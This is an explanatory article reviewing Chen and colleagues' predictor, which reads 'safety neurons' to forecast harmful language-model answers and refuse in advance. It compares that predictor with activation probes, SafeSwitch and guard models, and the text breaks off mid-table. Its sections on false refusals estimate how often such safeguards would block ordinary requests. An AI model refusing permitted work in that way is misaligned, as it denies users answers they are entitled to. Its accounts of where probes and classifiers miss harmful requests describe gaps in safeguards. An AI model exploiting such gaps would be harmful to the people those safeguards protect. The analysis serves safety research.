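# Predicting harmful language-model outputs from safety neurons: the proposal of Jianhui Chen and colleagues

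## What did Chen and colleagues propose, and how does the predictor work?

Developers usually give large language models safety training, which makes them more likely to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive help, but the models still produce some harmful answers. Jianhui Chen, Xiaozhi Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University searched several models for "safety neurons", the internal units that safety training affects most and that in turn affect how safe the answers are. As an application, they built a small classifier that uses the activity of these neurons to predict whether an answer will be harmful, after the model has processed the prompt but before it starts to answer. If the classifier predicts harm, the system refuses. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

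Chen, Wang and their co-authors first posted the paper in June 2024 as *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. Chen and Wang contributed equally. The October 2025 revision, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Both versions are mainly about what safety training does inside a model. The safeguard comes near the end, and the authors call it a "preliminary use case" in the 2024 text.

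The paper's figures differ between versions. The 2024 experiments cover three models of roughly seven billion parameters each (Meta's Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B). A third-party summary of the 2025 version, Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, lists a fourth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and reports an average accuracy of 76.2% for the predictor, compared with 79.4% in the 2024 text. The summary describes the same methods for choosing neurons and for safety training as the 2024 text, but it doesn't explain how Chen and colleagues labelled answers or fitted the classifier, so the description below follows the June 2024 version.

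### Neurons, activations and three copies of one model

All of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block takes in a list of 4,096 numbers, expands it to 11,008, and compresses it back to 4,096 with a matrix called the down projection. In this work, a neuron is one of the 11,008 positions in the expanded list, and its activation is the number in that position at a given token, just before the down projection.

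Each neuron has its own fixed vector v in the down projection, and the activation a sets how much of that vector the block adds to its output:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₁₀₀₈v₁₁₀₀₈

With 32 layers, Llama-2-7B has 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 neurons.

Chen and colleagues compare the same model at three stages of training. The Base model has only been pre-trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They produce the SFT model by supervised fine-tuning, training the Base model to follow instructions on ShareGPT, a collection of about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots. They then produce the DPO model by training the SFT model further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The pairs come from HH-Harmless, a set of about 42,500 pairs in which the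 preferred answer is the less harmful one.

Comparing neurons between training stages makes sense only if each neuron keeps its identity through training. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so the neuron in a given position could end up with a different function. Chen and colleagues therefore train with (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns factors that multiply the activations. It adjusts about 0.005% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would. However, developers often do fine-tune all the weights, and the authors list the effect of full fine-tuning on safety neurons as unknown.

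### How the authors find safety neurons

Chen and colleagues search for safety neurons by ranking neurons and then testing the top-ranked ones. For the ranking, the SFT model answers 200 prompts from HH-Harmless, with up to 256 tokens per answer, and they run both the SFT and the DPO model over the resulting text. Each neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two models, taken over all the answer tokens, about 40,000 in total. A high score means only that safety training altered the neuron, so they also test whether the top-ranked neurons affect behaviour. While the Base or SFT model writes an answer, they overwrite these neurons' activations, token by token, with the values that the DPO model produces for the same text. This makes the answers safer, and according to the abstract of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, copying the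 activations of about 5% of neurons restores over 90% of the safety performance. Blocks of neurons from further down the ranking have much less effect. In the 2024 version, they keep about 20,000 neurons, or 5.7% of Llama-2-7B's 352,256.

Training changed most of those 20,000 safety neurons only a little. The cut-off for the label is a change score of around 0.035, and only 876 neurons in Llama-2-7B score above 0.1. This is one reason a predictor might do well enough using only the neurons that changed most.

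### Building the predictor

The predictor uses the ranking, but it only reads the model's activations and does not overwrite them. Chen and colleagues build it as follows.

1. They run a prompt through the model once.
2. At the last token of the prompt, they record the activations of the safety neurons with the highest change scores, typically the top 1,500.
3. They let the model write its answer, up to 128 tokens, by greedy decoding, which means that the model always takes the most probable next token.
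4. A separately trained cost model gives the answer a cost score, where lower is safer. If the score is above 0, the authors label the recorded activations harmful (1), and otherwise harmless (0).
5. After repeating this over a dataset of prompts, they fit a logistic regression to the pairs of activations and labels. They use the implementation in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, with its default settings.
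6. In use, the system needs only steps 1 and 2. It feeds the activations to the fitted regression and refuses if the regression predicts harm.

The regression computes

p = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the list of 1,500 activations, w is a list of 1,500 weights, b is a single constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer will be harmful. Each activation raises or lowers the estimate in proportion to its weight, and the sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. By default, the predictor predicts a harmful answer when p is above one half, that is, when w·a + b is above zero. The defaults also include a penalty on large weights, which is a sensible precaution with so many inputs.

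The predictor therefore has 1,501 parameters to learn. Chen and colleagues also fit a version on 150 neurons, which has 151 parameters. The figures 1,500 and 150 refer to neurons, not training prompts, though the main text of the 2024 version is easy to misread on this point.

The prediction takes little extra computation. The model has to process the prompt anyway before it can write its first token, so if the system lets it answer, the predictor adds only 1,500 multiplications and a sum. Papernotes puts the classifier's overhead in the 2025 version at less than 0.001 seconds. If the system refuses, it avoids the computation needed to write the answer. Chen and colleagues give this saving as their motive, and contrast the safeguard with Llama Guard, a separate classifier that they describe as catching harmful content after the model has produced it. The system still has to run the prompt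 through most of the network to read all the safety neurons, because in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B they are mostly in the deep layers.

To measure the predictor's accuracy, Chen and colleagues train it on prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions for testing model safety, and test it on four other datasets. For the safeguard, they instead train it on HH-Harmless, which also supplied the prompts for finding the neurons and the preference pairs for training the DPO model.

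### What the label means

The label in step 4 describes how this particular model will respond to the prompt, not whether the prompt itself is harmful. The 2024 paper gives two examples from the SFT version of Llama-2-7B. Asked for help stealing an ambulance, the model declines, and its answer gets a cost score of −19.625. Asked for pranks to play on a senile person, it gives a list that starts with hiding the person's glasses or hearing aids, and that answer scores 23.375. A filter that judged requests would have good reason to block the ambulance prompt, but the predictor should classify it as harmless and let the model respond, because the model will refuse in its own words.

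The same prompt can therefore have different labels for different models. A Base model, which has no training in how to respond to requests, might go along with the ambulance question, making the label 1, while a DPO model might refuse the pranks, making that label 0. Each predictor is thus specific to the model that produced its training answers. Further training changes both the model's activations and its answers, so a developer would have to collect new labels and refit the regression, or at least check that the old one still works.

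The labels also depend on the accuracy of the cost model, which comes from earlier work by Josef Dai and colleagues (2024). To check it, Chen's team had GPT-4 rate the harmlessness of the same answers, and the two sets of scores correlated at −0.77 (negative because a high GPT-4 rating means a safe answer and a high cost score means an unsafe one). That is decent agreement for comparing averages over many answers, but it is less reassuring for labels that depend on whether a single answer scores above or below zero. The labels for answers that score close to zero must be the least certain.

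Two settings in step 3 further limit what the label captures. Answers are cut off at 128 tokens, so one that would turn harmful only after that point counts as harmless. Greedy decoding also gives each prompt only one answer, whereas deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probability, so they may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. The regression outputs a probability, p, but it was trained on one greedy answer per prompt, and the procedure does not tie p to the share of randomly sampled answers that would be harmful.

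### Chosen during the answer, read before it

Chen and colleagues choose the neurons by how they behave while the model writes an answer, averaged over about 200 tokens per prompt, but the predictor reads them at a single token before the answer begins.

The last prompt token is still a reasonable place to look, because the activations there help determine the answer's first token. Refusals tend to be recognizable from their first words (the ambulance answer opens with "I'm sorry"), so a refusal is probably already largely determined at the last prompt token. This would explain why prediction is possible, but not why the predictor should use safety neurons in particular.

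The 2024 version also tests choosing neurons from the prompt instead. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by their change at the last prompt token, copied in the DPO model's activations for the top 20,000, and compared the results with their usual selection. For the Base version of Llama-2-7B, the usual selection was much better, with an average cost score of −4.73 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, against +4.51 for neurons chosen at the last prompt token. For the SFT version, the two selections scored almost the same (−7.96 against −7.99). But this experiment measures how well the neurons steer a model, and a neuron can be useful for prediction without being useful for steering. Neurons chosen at the last prompt token might well predict better at that token, even though they steer the Base model worse.

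Examining the neurons also gives little insight into what the predictor detects. When Chen and colleagues looked up which words the top safety neurons promote, they found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. They say they have identified which neurons matter, but not how those neurons work. The weights w therefore cannot be read as a list of dangerous topics. The predictor is a statistical fit to past answers, so it has to be judged by how well it performs on new prompts.

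### An aligned model comes first

Computing a change score requires a second model for comparison, so the method depends on a model that has already had safety training. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work on making unaligned models safer. It is a serious limitation for that purpose, because the DPO model has to run alongside the weaker model throughout every answer to overwrite its activations token by token.

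The predictor needs the DPO model only once, to decide which neurons to read, and then runs on a single model. The choice of models to compare also doesn't seem to matter much, since in the 2024 experiments a neuron ranking from Base against DPO worked about as well for steering as one from SFT against DPO. Still, a developer who has produced a DPO model would normally deploy it. The predictor would then have to be useful as a second safeguard in addition to safety training, catching the harmful answers that the DPO model still gives, which are rarer than a Base model's.

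## How accurate is the predictor, and do safety neurons predict better than other neurons?

In the June 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B, the predictor was right for an average of 79.4% of prompts across four datasets it had not been trained on. The same regression using randomly chosen neurons was right for 78.8%. The predictor therefore works moderately well, but most of its accuracy does not depend on choosing safety neurons.

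### The transfer test

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the BeaverTails-trained predictor on four other collections. JailbreakLLMs contains 390 prompts from four online platforms, written to get around a model's safety training. HarmBench has 400 prompts. HH-Harmless and RedTeam contain messages from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

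To test whether safety neurons predict better than other neurons, Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of regression on two sets of random neurons. One set has the same number of neurons in each layer as the safety neurons. The other comes entirely from the last layer, on the idea that neurons there act most directly on the output. For each set, the researchers averaged the results of five random draws. They also calculated the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

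| Input to the regression | JailbreakLLMs | HarmBench | HH-Harmless | RedTeam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 safety neurons | 78.2 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| 150 random neurons, matched by layer | 74.4 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| 150 random neurons, last layer | 76.4 | 69.0 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| 1,500 safety neurons | 80.5 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| 1,500 random neurons, matched by layer | 80.8 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
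| 1,500 random neurons, last layer | 79.9 | 69.8 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 78.5 |
| None (always guess the more common label) | 54.6 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 65.8 as printed; 61.5 recalculated |

Chen and colleagues do not say how many BeaverTails prompts they used for training.

Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 65.8% for always guessing the more common label, which looks like a misprint. That is the RedTeam figure, and the four entries average 61.5%. With the corrected average, the predictor's lead over guessing grows from 13.6 points to 17.9. The lead is smallest on HarmBench, at 10.5 points.

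Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the activations came from the Base, SFT or DPO version of Llama-2-7B. The DPO version seems unlikely because its answers to HarmBench have an average cost score of −11.0, far on the safe side of zero. Always guessing "harmless" would probably be right for much more than 62% of them. If the test used the Base or SFT version, a developer can't infer from the 79.4% accuracy how well the predictor would find the rarer harmful answers of a model that has already had safety training.

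### How large is the advantage of safety neurons?

With 1,500 neurons, the layer-matched random set does slightly better than the safety neurons on three of the four benchmarks, by 0.3 points on JailbreakLLMs and 0.6 points on both HH-Harmless and RedTeam. The safety neurons' average lead of 0.6 points comes entirely from HarmBench, where they score 72.5% and the random set scores 69.1%. Without HarmBench, the random neurons would lead by half a point on average.

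The HarmBench gap could be partly chance. If the test used all 400 prompts, 3.4 points is about 14 prompts. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n prompts is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which for p = 0.725 and n = 400 gives 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval around the safety neurons' score therefore runs from about 68% to 77%, and the random neurons' score lies inside it. That is only a rough comparison, because both classifiers faced the same prompts, and the uncertainty in the gap depends on how often they disagreed. Chen and colleagues do not report this. If they disagreed on 15% of prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.9 points, and a gap of 3.4 would be suggestive at best.

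The authors don't state how many HarmBench prompts they used in this test either. They sampled 200 prompts per dataset for their other safety evaluations, but they can't have done so here for JailbreakLLMs, because no whole number of prompts out of 200 gives 54.6%. That figure does match 213 of the full dataset's 390 prompts, so they probably used all of HarmBench too. If they used only 200 HarmBench prompts, the standard error would rise to 3.2 points.

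Safety neurons do better in the smaller comparison, which uses 150 neurons. Their average lead over the layer-matched set is 2.8 points, mostly from HarmBench (6.8 points) and JailbreakLLMs (3.8 points). On the same assumption about disagreement, the HarmBench gap is more than three standard errors, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain it. The choice of random neurons might explain some of it. Chen and colleagues report the mean of the five random draws but not the spread, so the best draw may have come close to the safety neurons.

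Two other results count against a general advantage for safety neurons. On HH-Harmless, random neurons do slightly better at both sizes, even though Chen and colleagues used that dataset to find the safety neurons and it would be expected to favour them if any benchmark did. On HarmBench, increasing the number of safety neurons from 150 to 1,500 lowers accuracy from 76.0% to 72.5%, a drop as large as the gap between safety and random neurons at 1,500 neurons. The extra neurons may have helped the regression fit patterns specific to BeaverTails, or the drop may be noise.

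The safety neurons' lead at 150 neurons also has little practical value. Reading 1,500 neurons takes almost no extra compute, so a developer has no reason to stop at 150. With 1,500, random neurons do nearly as well as safety neurons, and a developer can choose random neurons without a DPO model to compute change scores.

Papernotes' summary of the published version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, gives the 76.2% average without the models, test sets or baselines behind it. The difference from 79.4% could come from averaging over more models or from a change in the test, so it isn't good evidence that the predictor became less accurate. Without baselines, the average also doesn't show whether safety neurons predict better than random ones, though the published version might contain a stronger comparison. The summary lists the accuracy as a limitation and calls it insufficient for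 practical deployment.

### Why random neurons might predict almost as well

Chen and colleagues conclude from the 2024 results that safety neurons "encode more information about the safety of the model's outputs". They cite the higher averages, especially with fewer neurons, and the transfer across datasets. They also note that last-layer neurons have no advantage over neurons spread across layers.

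The same table also fits another explanation, in which information about the coming answer is present across much of the network but more concentrated in safety neurons. A small sample of random neurons would then miss some of this information, and a large sample would recover nearly all of it. The averages follow this pattern. With 150 neurons, the layer-matched random set achieves 83% of the safety neurons' improvement over guessing the more common label, and with 1,500 it achieves 97%.

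The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B). Every attention and feed-forward block reads its input from the stream and adds its output back. All the neurons in a layer therefore compute their activations from the same 4,096 numbers, each with its own weights. If those numbers reflect whether the model is about to refuse, many neurons' activations will vary with it, and a regression can combine many weak signals into a good prediction.

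In a related argument, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) conclude in *From Detection to Refusal* that any safety-related activity in neurons must come from transforming signals already in the residual stream. Their reason is that finding the harmful word in a prompt requires comparing tokens, which attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) can do and feed-forward neurons cannot.

They tested part of this account on six chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one mentioned something harmful, such as a bomb, and the other something harmless, such as a model. With these pairs they identified "detection heads", which attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement, and "refusal heads", whose outputs push the model towards refusing. They then swapped the detection heads' output between the two prompts in a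 pair and kept everything else fixed. In five of the six models, giving the harmful prompt the harmless prompt's output removed 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference in refusal-head activity between the prompts, and the reverse swap reproduced 39.4% to 70.6% of it. In Llama 3, the effects were much weaker, at 0.7% and 18.2%.

This is good evidence that attention heads add a safety signal to the residual stream, at least in those five models. Neurons in later layers can read it, whether or not safety training changed them. But Chu and colleagues did not train a predictor on random neurons, so they haven't shown how widely the signal can be read. They also chose their "safety neurons" differently from Chen and colleagues, who used change scores. Chu and colleagues chose neurons whose outputs align with the direction in the residual stream that separates refusals from helpful answers.

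A more direct test would train the regression on the residual stream at the last prompt token. If this predicted harmful outputs as accurately as using 1,500 safety neurons, there would be little reason to look for special neurons just to make predictions. The 2024 paper doesn't make this comparison.

### Causing safe answers and predicting them

The small gap in prediction does not undermine the evidence that safety neurons affect behaviour. When Chen and colleagues copied the DPO model's activations into the safety neurons, answers became much safer. They found no effect when they copied them into 20,000 random neurons, matched by layer. The difference was significant for every model they tried, with p-values between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸.

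A neuron can help predict whether an answer will be harmful without doing much to produce that answer, because its activation only has to vary with the answer's harmfulness. In the copying experiment, replacing a neuron's activation with the DPO model's changes the answer only if the two activations differ and the neuron's output affects what the model writes next. Most randomly chosen neurons don't meet the first condition, because safety training hardly changed their activations.

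Chu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by setting neurons' activations to zero, which can have a large effect even where safety training changed little. Zeroing up to 3% of neurons, starting with those they had identified as safety neurons, sharply reduced the activity of the refusal heads, while zeroing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Some neurons therefore seem to play a special part in refusal, even though a regression can predict the outcome from many others.

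### Would the accuracy hold on other prompts?

Testing on four new datasets is a strength of Chen's experiment, because classifiers trained on a model's internal activations often do much worse outside their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case with probes that detect malicious requests.

For each of seven models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, using the residual stream after the last layer at the prompt's last token. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. They then trained classifiers on malicious prompts from BeaverTailsEval and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. These classified only 10.5% to 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench as malicious. When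 the malicious training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions instead, the figure was between 0% and 7.5%.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to wording:

- A naive Bayes classifier, which used only counts of words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate when tested on the datasets it had trained on.
- When GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure (turning a request for bomb instructions into one about bread), the probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the results malicious.
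- When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless.
- On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, 40% to 80% were false alarms.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models were at least 96.5% accurate, so they could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones even though the probes had not learned to.

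These results apply only partly to Chen's predictor. Wang's malicious and harmless training prompts came from different datasets, so a probe could separate them by dataset style. Chen and colleagues removed that shortcut by taking all their training prompts from BeaverTails and labelling them by the model's answers. Their predictor also transferred much better, with between 72.5% and 82.8% accuracy using 1,500 safety neurons. The two studies' HarmBench figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted every HarmBench prompt as malicious, whereas Chen's labels depend on how the model answers, so always predicting "harmful" would not score 100% on them.

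Surface wording may also be a more legitimate cue for Chen's task. If a model tends to refuse whenever a prompt contains the word "steal", the word helps predict a harmless answer, even when the request is innocent. The cue would fail if the model responded differently to the same word in another kind of prompt.

Chen's four test sets do not cover that possibility well because they all consist mainly of attempts to get harmful answers. None resembles Alpaca or the everyday requests that make up most of a chatbot's traffic. The comparison with random neurons doesn't show how much the predictor relies on wording either, since random neurons also carry information about the words in a prompt. A word-count classifier like Wang's, trained on the same BeaverTails prompts and labels, would give a first estimate, but Chen and colleagues did not include one.

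## Does refusing on the prediction make a model safer, and how many harmless requests would it refuse?

In the June 2024 experiments, the system refused to answer when it predicted a harmful output, and the remaining answers had a lower average cost score for all three models. But Chen, Wang and colleagues did not report how many prompts the system refused, and they tested it only on prompts meant to provoke harmful outputs. If the predictor makes errors at the same rate on everyday requests, the system would refuse about one harmless request in five.

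### The safeguard experiment

Chen and colleagues trained the predictor on HH-Harmless, then averaged the cost scores of the answers that the safeguard let through. They chart the results for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They describe an obvious improvement on every benchmark for models without safety training, and a further improvement for the DPO models.

The DPO result matters more to a developer but is harder to interpret. Without the safeguard, the DPO version of Llama-2-7B has an average cost score of −11.0 on HarmBench. Suppose that 5% of its answers are harmful and score +10 on average. Stopping all of them would lower the average only to −12.1. The system could also lower the average by refusing harmless prompts, because removing any answer that scores above −11.0 lowers it, even an answer at −5, which the paper's cut-off counts as harmless. A modest fall in the average is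 therefore weak evidence that the safeguard caught the DPO model's rare harmful answers.

The regression may also have few harmful examples to learn from. The DPO model had already been trained on HH-Harmless, so its answers to those prompts are probably safer than its answers to new ones.

### What the average cost score can show

Because the average covers only accepted answers, almost any useful predictor will improve it. Let r be the share of harmful answers that the predictor stops, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly refuses. If the odds of harm are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmless ones, then

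odds among accepted answers = odds among all answers × (1 − r) / (1 − f).

The odds fall whenever r is larger than f, as it is for any predictor that does better than chance. The random-neuron predictors were almost as accurate as the safety-neuron predictor on the BeaverTails test, so they would probably lower the average cost score by nearly as much.

Refusing more prompts would usually lower the score further. A system that answered only the few prompts with the lowest predicted probability of harm would score very well but be almost useless. A developer judging the safeguard would need the refusal rate as well as the score, and preferably r and f separately.

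The paper also uses the cost model twice, first to label the training answers and then to score the accepted ones. If the cost model wrongly gives high scores to some kind of harmless answer, the regression learns to refuse the prompts that lead to it, and those refusals count as a safety gain. If it wrongly gives low scores to some kind of harmful answer, the regression learns to let those answers through, and the final score doesn't reflect the harm.

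The cost model's correlation of −0.77 with GPT-4's ratings is only partly reassuring. Chen and colleagues calculated it for one model, the SFT version of Llama-2-7B, on BeaverTails prompts, and it leaves about 40% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other (1 − 0.77² = 0.41). Having GPT-4 or human raters score the accepted answers would have been a better check.

The 2024 version reports no refusal rate and does not test the safeguard on ordinary requests. The abstract of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* mentions neither, nor does Papernotes' summary of that version. The abstract's claim that general ability is unaffected is about copying activations into the safety neurons. A model could keep all its abilities under that intervention and still be much less useful if the safeguard refused too often.

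### A worked example

The predictor's average accuracy of 79.4% allows a rough estimate of the missing refusal rate. If the predictor is right equally often about harmful and harmless answers, r is 79.4% and f is 20.6%.

If a model would give harmful answers to 350 of 1,000 red-team prompts, the safeguard would stop 278 of those answers and miss 72. It would also refuse 134 of the 650 prompts that the model would have answered harmlessly. Of the 588 answers it would let through, 72 would be harmful, so the harmful share would fall from 35% to about 12%.

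If the model received 1,000 ordinary prompts and would answer 10 of them harmfully, the safeguard would stop 8 of those answers but wrongly refuse about 204 of the other 990 prompts. Only about 4% of its refusals would prevent a harmful answer, compared with 67% on the red-team prompts. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, but harmless answers are so much more common in ordinary use that false refusals far outnumber correct ones even at a moderate error rate.

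A false refusal also does less harm on a red-team prompt than on an ordinary one, where the user usually loses an answer they had good reason to want. Many of the harmless answers to red-team prompts are already refusals, as with the request for help stealing an ambulance, and in those cases the safeguard only replaces the model's own refusal with a standard one.

The number of false refusals depends heavily on the assumption of equal accuracy. If 350 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a predictor that stops 54% of the harmful answers and refuses 7% of the harmless ones is also about 79.4% accurate, as is one that stops 97% and refuses 30%. On the ordinary prompts, the first would make about 69 false refusals and the second about 297.

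The error rate could also be different on ordinary prompts. A request for a pasta recipe may be so unlike the training prompts that the predictor easily classifies it as safe, in which case 204 is too high. But the regression was fitted only to attempts to provoke harm, so it was never trained to recognize everyday requests as safe.

### Moving the threshold

If 204 false refusals are too many, a developer can raise the threshold for refusing from a predicted harm probability of 0.5 to, say, 0.9. This reduces false refusals but lets more harmful answers through.

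How many more depends on how much the predictor's scores for harmful and harmless answers overlap. Chen and colleagues do not report the overlap, so the table is an illustration. It assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve, with the two curves equally wide and far enough apart to give 79.4% accuracy on both groups. The prompts are the same as in the worked example.

| Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers stopped | Red-team prompts: harmful share of accepted answers | Ordinary prompts: harmful answers stopped, of 10 | Ordinary prompts: false refusals, of 990 |
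|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 79% | 12% | 8 | 204 |
| 5% | 50% | 22% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 25% | 29% | 2 | 10 |

At a false-refusal rate that users might tolerate, this predictor would miss three quarters of the harmful answers.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured the same trade-off for probes that detect harmful requests. The main experiments cover 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each probe uses one direction in the residual stream, fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The usual overall measure for such probes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

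The best of the fitting methods had an average AUROC of 0.982, close to the 0.975 of a simpler one. But when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless prompts caused false alarms, the best method detected 79.7% of harmful prompts and the simpler one detected 70.6%. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but detected only 30.4% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends that researchers always report detection at a low false-alarm rate alongside AUROC.

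The 79.7% is a much stronger result than the 79.4% accuracy of Chen's predictor, because it comes with only 1% false alarms. But Llorente-Saguer's probes had an easier task. They separate harmful requests from harmless ones, most of which are everyday instructions, while Chen's predictor has to identify which hostile prompts the model will comply with.

A deployed system may not reach even the 79.7%. The test included 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% rate is based on seven or eight false alarms. Llorente-Saguer also chose the threshold using the test results, whereas a developer has to choose one before seeing the traffic. A threshold can be wrong for new prompts even if the probe ranks them well, which may partly explain why the probes of Wang and colleagues missed most of HarmBench.

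### SafeSwitch

False alarms also do less harm if the system responds to its predictions less drastically. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also predicts harmful answers from a model's internal activations. When it predicts one, it replaces the model's last matrix, which turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token, with a "refusal head". This is a copy of the matrix that Han and colleagues trained on refusals written by GPT-4, each with an explanation. The model then writes the rest of the answer itself, so it doesn't automatically refuse.

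The prediction combines two small neural networks. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful and the other the probability that the model will comply, and the system multiplies them:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance).

If the product is above 0.5, the system switches to the refusal head. The ambulance request should get a low product because the model is unlikely to comply. Han and colleagues found that this design scored at least four points higher on F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) than a single network that predicts harm directly. In the main experiments, the system predicts after the model has written three tokens, slightly later than Chen's predictor. Waiting for these tokens improves the estimate of compliance.

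Han and colleagues tested four models that already had safety training. For SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, which contain harmful requests, the table shows the percentage that each model complied with. XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful, Alpaca-eval compares answers to everyday instructions with GPT-4's answers, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. Higher is better on the last three. Each entry shows the result without SafeSwitch, then with it.

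| Model | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM | XSTest | Alpaca-eval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 → 6.6 | 19.2 → 7.6 | 73.5 → 62.5 | 32.6 → 30.6 | 68.1 → 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 → 11.1 | 28.1 → 9.0 | 70.5 → 61.5 | 37.9 → 34.9 | 53.7 → 53.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 → 9.0 | 36.8 → 9.5 | 74.0 → 54.0 | 28.6 → 27.0 | 44.6 → 44.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 → 7.6 | 37.1 → 12.6 | 79.0 → 55.5 | 37.7 → 32.2 | 58.4 → 58.4 |

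Han and colleagues report a reduction of about 80% in harmful outputs. The average reduction is 88% on SORRY-Bench and 67% on TrustLLM. But they trained the refusal head on requests from both benchmarks. When they trained Llama's refusal head on only one of them, harmful compliance on the other fell by about half, which is probably a better guide to performance on new kinds of request.

Refusing on the prediction mainly hurts performance on harmless requests that look dangerous. Scores on XSTest, which includes such requests, dropped by 9 to 23.5 points, and Ministral lost about 30% of its previous score. Alpaca-eval scores fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points, and TriviaQA scores hardly changed.

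Part of this selectivity comes from the refusal head, which doesn't force a refusal. When Han and colleagues left it on for every prompt, Llama's TriviaQA score fell by only 1.2 points, so a false alarm on a factual question would usually do little damage to Llama's answers. But Ministral's score fell from 58.4 to 25.1. SafeSwitch left Ministral's score unchanged, so its predictor must rarely have raised a false alarm on those questions.

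This suggests that a predictor of this kind can avoid refusing most ordinary requests, though it doesn't show that Chen's would. Han and colleagues trained one of their networks to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Chen's regression had no such training. Han and colleagues acknowledge that even with this training, SafeSwitch misclassifies some XSTest prompts, and they suggest that reading only the final token may lose information from earlier in the request.

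They used a threshold of 0.5 throughout the main comparison. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in an earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, that users can adjust the threshold to make the model more or less cautious. Results at several thresholds would show how much of the XSTest loss a developer could avoid, and how many more harmful answers would get through as a result.

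## How does it compare with separate harmfulness classifiers?

A guard model such as Llama Guard classifies text as harmful or harmless, while Chen's predictor estimates whether one particular model will give a harmful response. The predictor takes almost no compute to run, but it needs the model's activations, works only for the model it was fitted to, and can't identify the kind of harm. Chen and colleagues did not test it against a guard model in the 2024 version, so there is no evidence yet on which is more accurate. The closest available test is of SIREN, a 2026 system that also uses internal activations. SIREN mostly outperformed the guard models in its tests, but it had been trained for the same benchmarks.

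### How guard models work

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned, first from Llama-2-7B and later from models in the Llama 3 series, to classify text against a list of harm categories. It outputs a short verdict, with a code for the category if the text is unsafe. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, *Llama Guard*, the input is a user's prompt and, optionally, the assistant's answer. Llama Guard classifies the prompt if it is given alone, or the answer in the context of the prompt if both are given.

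Chen and colleagues contrast their safeguard only with moderation after generation. But Xuan, Mao and colleagues say in *ShieldHead* that Llama Guard identifies risks in both inputs and outputs. A developer can therefore use Llama Guard to refuse a prompt before the model writes anything, so early refusal is not unique to the predictor.

Other developers have built guard models in much the same way. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) list several, including WildGuard, which targets malicious intent and jailbreaks, and PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. They consider Alibaba's Qwen3Guard the state of the art among open-source guard models.

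### Judging a text or predicting an answer

A guard model that reads prompts should flag the ambulance request as harmful, but the predictor should not, because the language model refuses the request. A guard model that reads the answer should give the same result as the predictor, but it can't run until the answer exists.

| | Chen's predictor | Guard model reading the prompt | Guard model reading the answer |
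|---|---|---|---|
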